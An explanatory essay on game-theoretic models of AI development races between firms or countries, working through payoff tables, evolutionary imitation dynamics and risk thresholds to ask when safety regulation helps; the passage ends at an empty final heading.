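# When should regulators intervene in an AI race? What game-theoretic models say about which behaviour to promote and when rules are needed

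## What does it mean to model an AI race as a game?

An AI race is a competition between companies or countries to be the first to build a powerful AI system or to dominate some field with AI. Such races worry researchers because a developer that takes the time to test its system thoroughly may lose to one that skips the tests. Some researchers study the problem with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019 preprint; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2020) presents one such model, which has become the basis for a series of extensions. The model's best-known conclusion is that safety rules help only under certain conditions, and that under others a regulator would do better to encourage risk.

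To write down a game, a modeller has to specify the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. The players here are developers. The Conversation article *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, written for general readers by the researchers who built the model, points out that some races are between companies and others between countries, and that the goal may be marketing software or military hardware. Each of these races is a separate game with its own payoffs. The strategies are safe development, which costs more and is slower, and unsafe development, which skips precautions and risks a disaster.

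A small worked case comes from Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round two developers share a market worth 4 units in proportion to their speed. Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and safe work costs 1 unit. A developer's payoff for the round is then:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
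|---|---|---|
| **Works safely** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Works unsafely** | 2.4 | 2 |

A developer gets a higher payoff from unsafe work whether its rival works safely (2.4 against 1) or unsafely (2 against 0.6). Both developers therefore work unsafely. This is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only its own. The developers do not face a dilemma yet, because they get 2 each when both work unsafely and only 1 each when both work safely. Game theorists call this a deadlock.

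### The same race as three different games

The conflict appears once the final prize and the risk are included. In the experiment, the developer that has advanced furthest at the end wins 100 units, and tied developers split the prize. A winner that has worked unsafely throughout loses everything with a fixed probability, called the disaster probability. The race lasts nine rounds on average. The next table is calculated from these rules, not reported by Fernández Domingos and Han, and assumes that each developer picks one way of working and keeps to it for the whole race.

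| Disaster probability | Both safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 30% | 59 | 5.4 | 85.1 | 47.6 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |

At 10% the race is still a deadlock. A developer does better by working unsafely whether its rival is safe or unsafe, and two unsafe developers do slightly better than two safe ones.

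At 30%, the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Unsafe work still gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the rival does (85.1 against 59 if the rival works safely, 47.6 against 5.4 if it doesn't), so both choose it and each gets 47.6. If both had worked safely, each would have got 59.

At 60% the game is a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. Safe work now has the higher payoff if the rival is safe (59 versus 48.6), and unsafe work has the higher payoff if the rival is unsafe (27.2 versus 5.4). There are therefore two equilibria, one with both developers safe and one with both unsafe. Each developer has to guess what its rival will do, and on these figures safe work has the higher expected payoff only if the developer is at least 68% confident that its rival will be safe too.

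A regulator who wants both developers to work safely needs different approaches in the 30% race and the 60% race. In the prisoner's dilemma, assurances do not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will be safe still gains 26 units by being unsafe. The regulator has to threaten an expected penalty larger than that and maintain the threat, since the temptation returns as soon as enforcement stops. In the coordination game, neither developer needs a penalty to stay safe once both are safe. If both are unsafe, however, neither wants to switch alone, because doing so would lose it about 22 units. A temporary penalty would get both to switch, and so might inspections or published test results that raise each developer's confidence in the other's safety above 68%.

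Writers on AI policy disagree about which game describes an AI race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks that uses game-theoretic scenarios, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most human intellectual work) as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is the dominant strategy. The paper rejects this argument because it overrates the prize and underrates the dangers. The two tables above suggest why this disagreement is hard to settle by logic. The 30% and 60% rows differ only in the size of the risk, so people who disagree about the risk will disagree about the game.

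Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem: every company would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes that it does better by defecting. The usual definition, which they take from the philosopher Jon Elster, requires defection to pay regardless of what others do. They loosen it to "given what we expect others will do", and the looser wording takes in the coordination game along with the prisoner's dilemma. (Their own account of the race to the bottom has a single, bad equilibrium, so there they seem to have the prisoner's dilemma in mind.)

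They also list five factors that make cooperation more likely, four of which correspond to the four payoffs in a row of the table. Companies cooperate more readily when mutual caution has a high payoff, when a cautious company loses little to a reckless rival, when that rival gains little, and when mutual recklessness is bad for everyone. The fifth factor is trust, which corresponds to the 68% in the coordination game. A policy that changes any of the four payoffs can turn one game into another, whereas a policy that changes only trust helps only in the coordination game. Askell and colleagues add that companies can cooperate in this sense by agreeing not to compete on safety, while still competing on everything else.

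Fernández Domingos and Han tested how closely people behave as these payoffs imply. They had 338 paid participants play the race in pairs, with maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. Participants chose unsafe work in 64%, 56% and 56% of cases respectively, and the preregistered comparison, between 60% and 90%, showed no difference. In an exploratory analysis, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's unsafe choice in the previous round. This is roughly what one would expect where each side's caution depends on the other's.

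Unsafe play in 56% of cases under a 90% risk is less reckless than it looks, because participants could switch from round to round and their risk grew with the share of unsafe rounds. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe round in a nine-round race is enough to win the whole prize, with a 10% chance of losing everything. By the same sort of calculation as before, that is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe. The race is therefore a coordination game only if developers must choose once and for all. Which game a race is depends on the strategies the modeller allows as well as on the payoffs.

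### From two developers to a population

Listing a game's equilibria, or resting points, does not tell a regulator which one developers will reach. In an early AI race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams skimped on safety to finish first. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, objected that the model left out how teams might adapt their strategies over time. They turned to evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in 1973 to explain contests between animals. Han (2023) explains in *Evolutionary game theory* that the theory treats payoffs as fitness. A strategy that earns more becomes more common, and how much it earns depends on how common the other strategies are. Among developers, strategies spread because developers imitate each other, not through breeding as in animals.

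Han and colleagues model a population of developers, typically 100, who race one another in pairs. Each developer is always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

1. Each developer's success is its average payoff over races against the rest of the population.

2. From time to time a developer compares itself with another and may copy the other's strategy. The probability of copying follows the Fermi rule, 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is the other's payoff minus one's own and β measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. At β = 0 a developer copies at random. At β = 0.1, a common setting in the paper, a developer copies a rival that earns 10 units more with probability 73%, and one that earns 10 units less with probability 27%.

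3. Very occasionally a developer experiments with a strategy that nobody else is using. Han and colleagues assume that this happens so rarely that the population settles each trial before the next begins, so at most two strategies are present at once.

4. The newcomer's strategy then either dies out or takes over the whole population. The chance of a takeover, the fixation probability, is 1 / (1 + Σ), where Σ adds up, over every stage of the spread, the accumulated odds of losing a follower as against gaining one. At each stage those odds are e^(−β × gap), the gap now being the newcomer strategy's lead in average payoff. If payoffs did not matter, the chance would be 1 in 100 for a population of 100.

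5. The population therefore jumps between uniform states (all safe, all unsafe, all conditionally safe), and the takeover chances determine the share of time that it spends in each over the long run. These shares are the model's forecast of behaviour.

As an example, the 60% race can be modelled with 100 developers who are either always safe or always unsafe, with β = 0.1 and payoffs averaged per round. One unsafe newcomer among safe developers has a calculated chance of about 1 in 220 of taking over. This is lower than the 1 in 100 it would have by luck alone, because at first it earns less than the safe developers do. One safe newcomer among unsafe developers has a chance of only about 1 in 180,000. The first takeover is some 800 times as likely as the second, so in the long run the population is almost always unsafe, although every member would be better off if all were safe.

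For large populations there is a shortcut that avoids the sums. Strategy A is risk-dominant over strategy B, meaning that A is likelier to take over a population of B than the reverse, when

payoff(A against A) + payoff(A against B) > payoff(B against A) + payoff(B against B).

A is risk-dominant over B if it scores higher against a rival who is equally likely to play either. In the 60% race, safe work scores 59 + 5.4 = 64.4 and unsafe work scores 48.6 + 27.2 = 75.8, so unsafe work is risk-dominant. This is consistent with the 68% threshold, since safe work scores higher only when the rival is more than about 68% likely to work safely.

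A model in which a hundred developers gradually shift towards whichever behaviour has had the highest payoff is an odd picture of a contest between a handful of laboratories. It is still useful because it selects between equilibria when the payoffs alone allow two.

Every later argument about regulation in these models rests on two comparisons. The first, between the payoff when all developers are safe and the payoff when all are unsafe, determines which behaviour is collectively better, at least for the developers. The second, the risk-dominance test, determines which behaviour spreads. In the worked race, safe work becomes collectively better once the disaster probability passes about 13% (the collective threshold), but it spreads by imitation only above about 66% (the selection threshold). Below 13% and above 66%, developers left to themselves arrive at the better outcome. Between the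 two thresholds, unsafe work spreads even though safe work would be collectively better, and a rule could correct this.

That middle band, the dilemma zone, contains two kinds of game. In the worked example, the race is a prisoner's dilemma up to a disaster probability of about 51%. From there to 66%, it is a coordination game in which imitation leads to the worse outcome. A regulator can use the two comparisons to determine that a rule is needed and which behaviour it should promote, but not whether the rule must be permanent.

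### Modelling without data

All these thresholds depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Han and colleagues acknowledge this, and justify their approach by citing the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology is so widely used that it is hard to control. A regulator who waits for data on AI disasters may therefore get it too late to use it. In the meantime, regulators can use a model for conditional advice, such as to promote caution if the risk is above one level and the speed advantage is below another.

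This seems a fair reason to build a model, but it does not resolve the dilemma. The advice is only as reliable as the regulator's estimate of the risk, and Han concedes that the data needed for that estimate are usually missing early on.

There was also some doubt about whether an AI race existed. In their 2019 research agenda, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts assumed that an "AI bidding war" had already begun, and the preprint of the race model also treats the race as under way. The abstract of the published version, *To Regulate or Not*, is more cautious. It refers to an "alleged" race and relies on the Thomas theorem from sociology, which holds that if people believe a situation is real, it becomes real in its consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) gives this idea some support by describing how tempting it is for powerful actors to see AI as a race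 and neglect the dangers they share.

Askell and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that being first may not be worth much, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. There may also be no finishing line, only a constant effort to stay ahead. Without an advantage to being first, they say, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios, not as a prediction.

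Believing in a race matters more in some games than in others. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers cut corners whatever they believe about their rivals. In the 60% race, talk of ruthless competitors can be enough to make a developer less than 68% confident that its rivals will act safely, which gives it good reason to cut corners too.

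## In a short race, when are rules needed?

In the race model of Han and colleagues, a race is short when the final prize, divided by the number of rounds it takes to win, is far larger than the income developers can earn in each round. The outcome then depends almost entirely on speed. They conclude that in a short race a regulator should enforce safety only when the probability of disaster is in a middle range, and should leave developers alone when it is higher or lower. The limits of that range come from two payoff tables, one for a single round and one for the whole race.

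### The rules of the race

Two developers compete for a prize, B, which goes to the first to dominate some field through AI. They also sell intermediate products in a market worth b per round. Safe work costs c per round and takes a developer one step forward. Unsafe work avoids that cost and takes a developer s steps forward, where s, the speed advantage, is greater than 1. A safe developer needs W rounds to reach the prize, and an unsafe one needs W/s. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a follow-up to the model, lets the race horizon W be an average. In that version, the race has a fixed probability of continuing after each round, which is 99% for an average of 100 rounds.

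Unsafe work carries two risks. In each round, someone may discover the missing precautions, with detection probability p_fo, and the developer then earns nothing in that round. A disaster may also occur, with probability p_r, which is halved for a developer that skips precautions only half the time.

For a single round, these rules give the following payoffs:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
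|---|---|---|
| **Works safely** | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c |
| **Works unsafely** | (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 |

Two safe developers split the market equally and each pay for their precautions. If only one is safe, they split the market in proportion to their speeds, but the safe one gets all of it if the unsafe one is caught. Two unsafe developers split the market equally if neither is caught, and if only one is caught, the other gets all of it. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, the four payoffs are 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2, the same as in the later experiment.

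The second table gives each strategy's average payoff per round over the whole race. SS, SU, US and UU stand for the four entries above, and the first letter shows the developer's own way of working.

| | Always safe rival | Always unsafe rival | Conditionally safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | B/(2W) + SS | SU | B/(2W) + SS |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + US) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + UU) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + (s/W) × [US + (W/s − 1) × UU]) |
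| **Conditionally safe** | B/(2W) + SS | (s/W) × [SU + (W/s − 1) × UU] | B/(2W) + SS |

Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and share the prize, which comes to B/(2W) per round for each. A safe developer facing an unsafe one loses the race and earns only its income from each round. The unsafe developer wins the whole prize in W/s rounds, or sB/W per round, and keeps it with probability 1 − p_r. Two unsafe developers share the prize, also after W/s rounds. A conditionally safe developer works safely in every round unless its rival is unsafe, in which case it works safely for one round and unsafely for the rest.

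Han and colleagues set B at 10,000 and W at 100, so a safe developer that won alone would gain 100 per round from the prize, 25 times the value of the market. Suppose the disaster probability is 60% and nobody detects unsafe work. Two safe developers then get 51 each, 50 from the prize and 1 from the market. An unsafe developer facing a safe one would get 150 + 2.4 = 152.4 without a disaster, but it has only a 40% chance of avoiding one, so it gets 61.0 on average. Its safe rival gets 0.6. Two unsafe developers would get 75 + 2 = 77 each without a disaster, or 30.8 on average. So each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but when both are unsafe, each gets about 20 less per round than if both were safe.

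### Where the two thresholds come from

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when

B/(2W) + SS > (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + UU).

In a short race the market incomes SS and UU are tiny beside the prize, so Han and colleagues drop them. Dividing both sides by B/(2W) leaves 1 > (1 − p_r) × s, which rearranges to

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This is the collective threshold. It compares the chance of losing everything with the time saved by skipping precautions.

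The selection threshold comes from the risk-dominance test. Safe work earns half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Unsafe work earns the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, which makes one and a half prizes, won s times as fast and kept with probability 1 − p_r. Safe work passes the test when 1/2 > (1 − p_r) × s × 3/2, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

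For a speed advantage of 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range below 33% the innovation zone, where unsafe work spreads and is also better for the developers as a group. The range above 78% is the compliance zone, where safe work spreads and is also better for the group. According to them, a rule raises social welfare only in the dilemma zone between the two thresholds. Social welfare in this model means the developers' average payoff and excludes harm to anyone else.

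Han and colleagues checked these boundaries by simulating a population of 100 developers with a detection probability of 50%. Unsafe developers took over when the disaster probability was 60%, but always safe and conditionally safe developers took over when it was 90%. The pattern held across a range of speeds and risks, and when they made imitation less sensitive to payoffs. With the worked example's payoffs and a 60% disaster probability, a single unsafe newcomer has a calculated chance of about 65% of taking over a safe population, compared with 1% by luck alone.

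Detection hardly matters in a short race. Catching every unsafe round would lower the collective threshold only from 34% to 32% and the selection threshold from 78% to 76% (calculated with market incomes included). A caught developer loses at most 2.4 units of income for the round, but it keeps its lead and goes on to win a prize worth 150 per round. Han and colleagues also considered a harsher version, in which a caught developer also loses its income in later rounds, and found the same result for short races. A regulator who wants to change behaviour in this race therefore has to threaten the prize or slow the developer down.

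### One zone, two kinds of game

As in the experimental race, the dilemma zone is part prisoner's dilemma and part coordination game. Once everyone is safe, a developer gains by turning unsafe only if (1 − p_r) × sB/W exceeds B/(2W), which holds when the disaster probability is below 1 − 1/(2s), or about 67% here. The next table has one row for each situation, calculated from the payoffs above assuming no detection.

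| Disaster probability | Both safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 0.6 | 121.9 | 61.6 | Deadlock: unsafe work is better for both |
| 60% | 51 | 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 51 | 0.6 | 45.7 | 23.1 | Coordination game in which unsafe work spreads |
| 90% | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | Coordination game in which safe work spreads |

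At 60%, a regulator has to remove a temptation of 10 per round throughout the race. At 70%, a temporary rule could be enough, but a developer does better by working safely only if it is at least 81% confident that its rival will too. At 90%, it needs to be only 17% confident.

Within the prisoner's dilemma, a higher probability of disaster strengthens the case for a rule and makes the rule easier to enforce. At a disaster probability of 35%, mutual safety would gain each developer only about 1 unit per round, and the regulator would have to counter a temptation of 48 units. At 65%, the gain is 24 units and the temptation is about 2. A regulator with limited powers could therefore achieve a good deal near the top of this range but very little near the bottom, where developers would gain little from mutual safety anyway.

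The speed advantage moves all three boundaries:

| Speed advantage | Mutual safety is better above | Mutual safety is stable above | Safe work spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 55% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | 89% |

The last row is surprising because the dilemma zone gets narrower when cutting corners gives a developer a bigger lead. Unsafe work does spread at higher levels of risk, but the zone shrinks from 61 percentage points wide at a speed advantage of 1.1 to 22 points at 3, because more of the risky races count as good for the developers.

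### What is finishing early worth?

That result depends on measuring payoffs as averages per round. A developer that wins the same prize in two-thirds of the time then counts as doing one and a half times as well. In the 20% row above, this is the only reason two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones.

Over the whole race, however, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones. The safe developers get 5,100 each in 100 rounds, while the unsafe developers, at a disaster probability of 20%, get an average of about 4,107 each in 67 rounds. The unsafe pair are better off only if the 33 rounds they saved are worth more than about 1,000 to each of them. That assumption would be reasonable if they could go straight on to another race with an equally large prize, but it is harder to accept if the prize is lasting dominance of a field, which can be won only once.

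If total payoffs are what matter, the collective threshold falls from 34% to less than 1%, and the selection threshold from 78% to about 66%. The innovation zone almost disappears, and if market income is ignored, neither threshold depends on the speed advantage. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is closer to this version, because it pays participants their total earnings and their speed does not affect the number of rounds. It used the same speed advantage of 1.5, and its selection threshold was also about 66% rather than 78%.

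The advice to leave risk-taking alone in a short race therefore needs more support than the formula 1 − 1/s provides. Han and colleagues warn that a safety rule in the innovation zone would destroy large gains from innovation, but in their example those gains are almost entirely time saved. A regulator would have to know what an earlier finish is worth, and to whom, before treating a safety rule at 20% risk as over-regulation. The existence of a dilemma zone depends less on how payoffs are counted. At a disaster probability of 60%, either way of counting shows unsafe work spreading even though developers would do better if they all worked safely.

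### Does high risk make rules unnecessary?

Above the selection threshold, developers are supposed to need no rules because the danger is enough to make them act safely. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* limits the need for additional measures to the dilemma zone, and Han wrote in 2023 that the other two zones require no regulation. The original paper, however, allows that encouragement may help even in the compliance zone if developers are still experimenting and don't yet imitate success closely enough. It also holds that regulating unsafe behaviour there would have no effect.

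The 90% row of the table is a problem for that claim. If both developers are unsafe, each gets 7.7. A developer that became safe on its own would give up its small chance of keeping the prize and get only 0.6, because its rival would win the race. Both being unsafe is therefore still a Nash equilibrium, even though each developer has a 90% chance of losing everything and would get 51 if both were safe. With these payoffs, neither developer gains by becoming safe on its own until the probability of disaster passes 99%.

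In the model, a population of unsafe developers can become safe through experiment and imitation. Occasionally one developer tries working safely, and by chance some others copy it although it earns less than they do. In a population of 100, safe developers earn less than unsafe ones until there are 18 of them. From then on they meet each other often enough to earn more, so others tend to copy them. The calculated chance that a single always safe newcomer's behaviour spreads to the whole population is about 1 in 6,600. For a conditionally safe newcomer it is about 1 in 900, because it loses less when it meets unsafe rivals.

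Under the model's assumptions, a safe population is so unlikely to become unsafe that one can ignore the possibility, and in the long run the population is therefore almost always safe. But getting there can take a long time, because an industry that starts out unsafe may need many hundreds of failed experiments before one succeeds, and in the model each must end before the next begins. If the prize can be won only once, the race will be over long before then.

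The wait could be much shorter in a small industry. With five developers instead of 100, a single newcomer that always acts safely has a calculated 16% chance of converting the rest. But that chance depends on the others often copying a rival that earns less than they do. If they responded to payoffs ten times as strongly, it would fall to about 1 in 9,400. Following profit closely helps developers stay safe once they are safe, but it also makes them less likely to move away from an unsafe start.

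An industry could plausibly start out unsafe. Suppose that early products carry a disaster probability of 20%, at which unsafe work is every developer's best choice, and that the risk rises to 90% as the technology becomes more powerful. The industry has then moved from the innovation zone to the compliance zone with its developers still working unsafely. A rule that made them all safe would raise each one's payoff from 7.7 to 51, and none would want to return to unsafe work if the regulator later withdrew the rule. A rule can therefore have a large effect in the compliance zone, provided that developers are not already complying.

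It is uncertain how far people would come to act safely without rules. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model to the choices in their experiment. When imitation responds strongly to payoffs, conditional safety dominates in the model at a maximum risk of 90%. But in the version that best matched the participants, imitation responded very weakly to payoffs and strategies often changed at random. The participants played a single short race and had no population of past winners to copy, so the experiment is a weak test of long-run imitation, though it may be a fairer test of behaviour in a race that happens only once.

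### Why the threat to retaliate fails

A conditionally safe developer in effect threatens to retaliate. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, such a threat often sustains cooperation because a player that cheats gains once and then suffers for many rounds. In the short race, the threat has very little effect. At 60% risk, an always unsafe developer gets 61.0 per round against an always safe rival and 60.8 against a conditionally safe one.

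Retaliation does little in a short race because the first round decides the winner. In that round, the unsafe developer moves 1.5 steps and its conditionally safe rival moves one. From the second round on, the rival retaliates by working unsafely too, so both advance at the same speed and the half-step lead never closes. In this model, any lead at the finish wins the whole prize. Retaliation cuts the unsafe developer's market income from 2.4 to 2 per round but doesn't reduce the 150 per round it gets from the prize. This is why Han and colleagues found the same threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), for both safe strategies, and much the same results when they left conditional safety out of the simulations. Retaliation matters more in a long race, where market income outweighs the prize.

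A smaller prize can also change the result. In the experimental race, where the prize is 100, a conditionally safe player facing an always unsafe one can expect about 16.6 in total. It loses the race but collects market income without any risk, since only winners can suffer a disaster. Two always unsafe players can expect 6.8 each when the maximum risk is 90%. Either would therefore gain by switching to conditional safety, so the unsafe equilibrium does not hold. Fernández Domingos and Han report that conditional safety is the only equilibrium at that level of risk among the four strategies they considered. In the race with a prize of 10,000, the conditionally safe developer can expect 2.0 and two unsafe ones 7.7 each, so the unsafe equilibrium survives.

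Conditional safety also removes the advantage of being unsafe for just one round, a benefit that can't be seen with the three strategies of the 2020 model. As in the experimental race, a developer can beat an always safe rival with a single unsafe round at the start, here with less than a 1% chance of disaster even when the maximum risk is 90%. Its payoff is about 100 per round, compared with 51 for staying safe, so a population of always safe developers is vulnerable to this strategy at any level of risk. A conditionally safe rival would respond with an unsafe round of its own and draw level, leaving the first developer with roughly the 51 it would have had by staying safe.

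Fernández Domingos and Han point out that earlier race models often omit a strategy that starts unsafely and then copies its rival. Many of their participants behaved roughly this way, choosing unsafe work in the first round and responding to their opponent later. When such developers are in the race, a high probability of disaster no longer protects an industry whose members always work safely. Its members would have to watch one another's work closely enough to notice a single unsafe round, and be willing to respond to it.

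## Why does the length of the race change which behaviour to promote?

In a long race, developers earn far more from the market along the way than from the final prize. Han and colleagues find that safe and conditionally safe developers then prevail at levels of risk where unsafe ones would take over a short race. At a disaster probability of 60%, this also leaves developers better off. At lower probabilities, safe work can still spread even though developers would earn more if they all worked unsafely. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should promote risk-taking in that case, which is the opposite of their advice for the dilemma zone of a short race.

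### How the thresholds move with the horizon

The short-race formulas ignore market income. With market income included, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when

p_r > 1 − (B + 2W × SS) / (sB + 2W × UU).

As the horizon W grows, the prize B matters less and less, and the collective threshold approaches

1 − SS/UU = 1 − (b − 2c) / (b × (1 − p_fo²)).

The limit no longer depends on the speed advantage s, because two equally fast developers split the market evenly at any speed. With no detection, the limit is 2c/b, the share of market revenue that two safe developers spend on precautions. In the standard example, they spend 2 of every 4 units of revenue, so the limit is 50%.

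The selection threshold depends on which kind of safe developer meets the unsafe ones. In a very long race, always safe developers pass the risk-dominance test against always unsafe ones when

p_r > 1 − (SS + SU) / (US + UU).

Conditionally safe developers pass it when

p_r > ½ × (1 − SS/UU),

which is exactly half the collective threshold. The next table gives all three thresholds for a prize of 10,000, a speed advantage of 1.5 and no detection. The figures are calculations from the payoff formulas, not results that Han and colleagues report.

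| Race horizon (W) | Prize per round (B/W) | Mutual safety is better above | Conditional safety spreads above | Always safe work spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 34% | 77% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 37% | 70% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 45% | 44% | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 50% | 25% | 64% |

In a race of 1,000 rounds, unsafe work spreads when the risk is between 37% and 70%, although developers would do better if all were safe. In a race of a million rounds, developers would do better if all were unsafe when the risk is between 25% and 50%, but conditional safety spreads instead. The risk above which conditional safety spreads and the risk above which developers do better if all are safe are equal at about 9,100 rounds. At that length the prize is worth about 1.1 per round, close to the 1 unit per round that each of two safe developers makes in the market. Han and colleagues also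 put the change at around 10,000 rounds.

The last column never falls below the collective threshold. If developers could only be always safe or always unsafe, and nobody detected unsafe work, a very long race would still have the familiar kind of dilemma zone, from 50% to 64%, in which a regulator should promote safety. A long race therefore reverses the advice only if there are also conditionally safe developers or a substantial chance of detection.

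### The part played by conditional safety

Retaliation fails in a short race because a half-step lead from the first round wins the whole prize. In a very long race the prize hardly counts, so an unsafe developer gains only one round of extra market income before its conditionally safe rival starts to work unsafely too. These are the payoffs per round at a disaster probability of 40%, with no detection:

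| | Always safe rival | Always unsafe rival | Conditionally safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Always unsafe** | 1.44 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Conditionally safe** | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An unsafe developer can earn 1.44 by exploiting an always safe rival for the whole race, but it earns only 1.2 against a conditionally safe rival, the same as against another unsafe developer.

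The surprising entry is the 2 that a conditionally safe developer earns against an unsafe one. Both work unsafely in every round after the first and split the market equally. The 40% risk of disaster cuts the unsafe developer's payoff from 2 to 1.2, but the conditionally safe developer keeps its full 2. In the model, risk rises with the share of unsafe rounds, so the conditionally safe developer should face a risk of almost 40%, but its payoff formula includes no such risk.

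In a short race, the omission makes no practical difference, because the conditionally safe developer loses the prize anyway. In a long race, the effect is large. If the conditionally safe developer bore the risk from its own unsafe rounds, it too would earn 1.2 against an unsafe rival. Its selection threshold would rise from 25% to 50%, the same as the collective threshold, and conditional safety would no longer cause excessive caution when there is no detection.

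The forecasts below show how much depends on this entry. They use the same imitation method, with 100 developers and β = 0.1. At a 40% risk, developers do better if they are all unsafe.

| Strategies available | Share of time that the population is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Always safe and always unsafe only | over 99% |
| Conditional safety added, with no disaster risk when it retaliates | about 14% |
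| Conditional safety added, with the disaster risk of its unsafe rounds | about 76% |

One could defend the original payoff by saying that only the winner's shortcuts lead to disaster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that places developers in networks, describes the risk as growing with the precautions that the winning teams omit. A conditionally safe developer always loses to an unsafe one, so it would escape the disaster. That is plausible if the danger lies in the final system, but much less so if it lies in the products sold along the way, which make up nearly all of the business in a million-round race. The two developers also sell equally unsafe products in almost every round and finish half a step apart.

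Han and colleagues reach the same result in a different way. In one variant of the model, a disaster caused by an unsafe developer also wipes out its rival's gains. Conditional safety then has the same threshold as the collective one, and the long-race dilemma zone shrinks until it disappears. They present this as a benefit of shared risk, since it leads to more worthwhile risk-taking. It also means that the argument for encouraging risk depends on a developer being able to work unsafely without a resulting disaster harming its rival.

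Even with the original payoffs, the forecast of excessive caution in the 40% case also depends on assuming that one strategy always takes over completely before anybody tries another. One unsafe newcomer in a conditionally safe population earns 1.2 while the others earn about 1, so others tend to copy it. A conditionally safe newcomer among unsafe developers earns 2 while the others earn 1.2, so others tend to copy it too. Each strategy does well while it is rare, and when 80% of the population is conditionally safe, both earn 1.2, the same as if everyone were unsafe. A population that stayed near this mixture would have no loss for a regulator to correct.

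It is uncertain whether real developers would be conditionally safe. Participants in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han responded to their rivals' choices. In regressions that controlled for race position, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. Participants who were ahead tended to choose unsafe work less often, and those who were behind more often. But the prize was worth about 11 per round in a market worth 4, which makes this a short race, so the experiment offers no direct evidence about how people behave when the prize hardly matters.

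### How detection can make developers too cautious

Detection provides a route to the reversal that does not need conditional safety. Cimpeanu and colleagues included only always safe and always unsafe developers. For one of their long races they set the horizon at a million rounds, the detection probability at 60% and the disaster probability at 10%. The payoffs per round in that race are:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
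|---|---|---|
| **Works safely** | 1 | 2.04 |
| **Works unsafely** | 0.86 | 1.15 |

Each developer gets a higher payoff from working safely, whatever its rival does, so both work safely and get 1 each. They would get 1.15 each if both worked unsafely, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma in which the tempting choice is to be safe. A safe developer gets 2.04 against an unsafe rival because it takes the whole market whenever customers find out that the rival skipped precautions.

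The next table covers very long races with any disaster probability. Its thresholds again come from the payoff formulas with the standard market and costs.

| Detection probability | Mutual safety is better above | Conditional safety spreads above | Always safe work spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 25% | 64% |
| 20% | 48% | 24% | 46% |
| 35% | 43% | 22% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | any risk |
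| 75% | any risk | any risk | any risk |

As the detection probability rises, the threshold for always safe work falls much faster than the collective threshold. The two cross at a detection probability of about 18%. When the detection probability is above about 49%, always safe work is risk-dominant over unsafe work even if disasters never happen. At 50%, always safe work therefore spreads at any level of risk, although two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones whenever the disaster probability is below 33%.

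The difference arises because detection hurts an unsafe developer more when its rival is safe. An unsafe developer that is caught loses customers to its rival. It can win customers back if the rival is also unsafe and gets caught, but not if the rival is safe. Two unsafe developers can therefore both do well at a level of detection that makes unsafe work a poor choice against a safe rival.

This version of the reversal does not rely on the doubtful payoff for conditional safety, but it assumes that customers switch to the safe product at once and return in the next round as if nothing had happened. If a scandal reduced demand for every developer's products, a safe developer would gain less when its rival was exposed, so the incentive to be safe would be weaker.

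### Does less monitoring leave developers better off?

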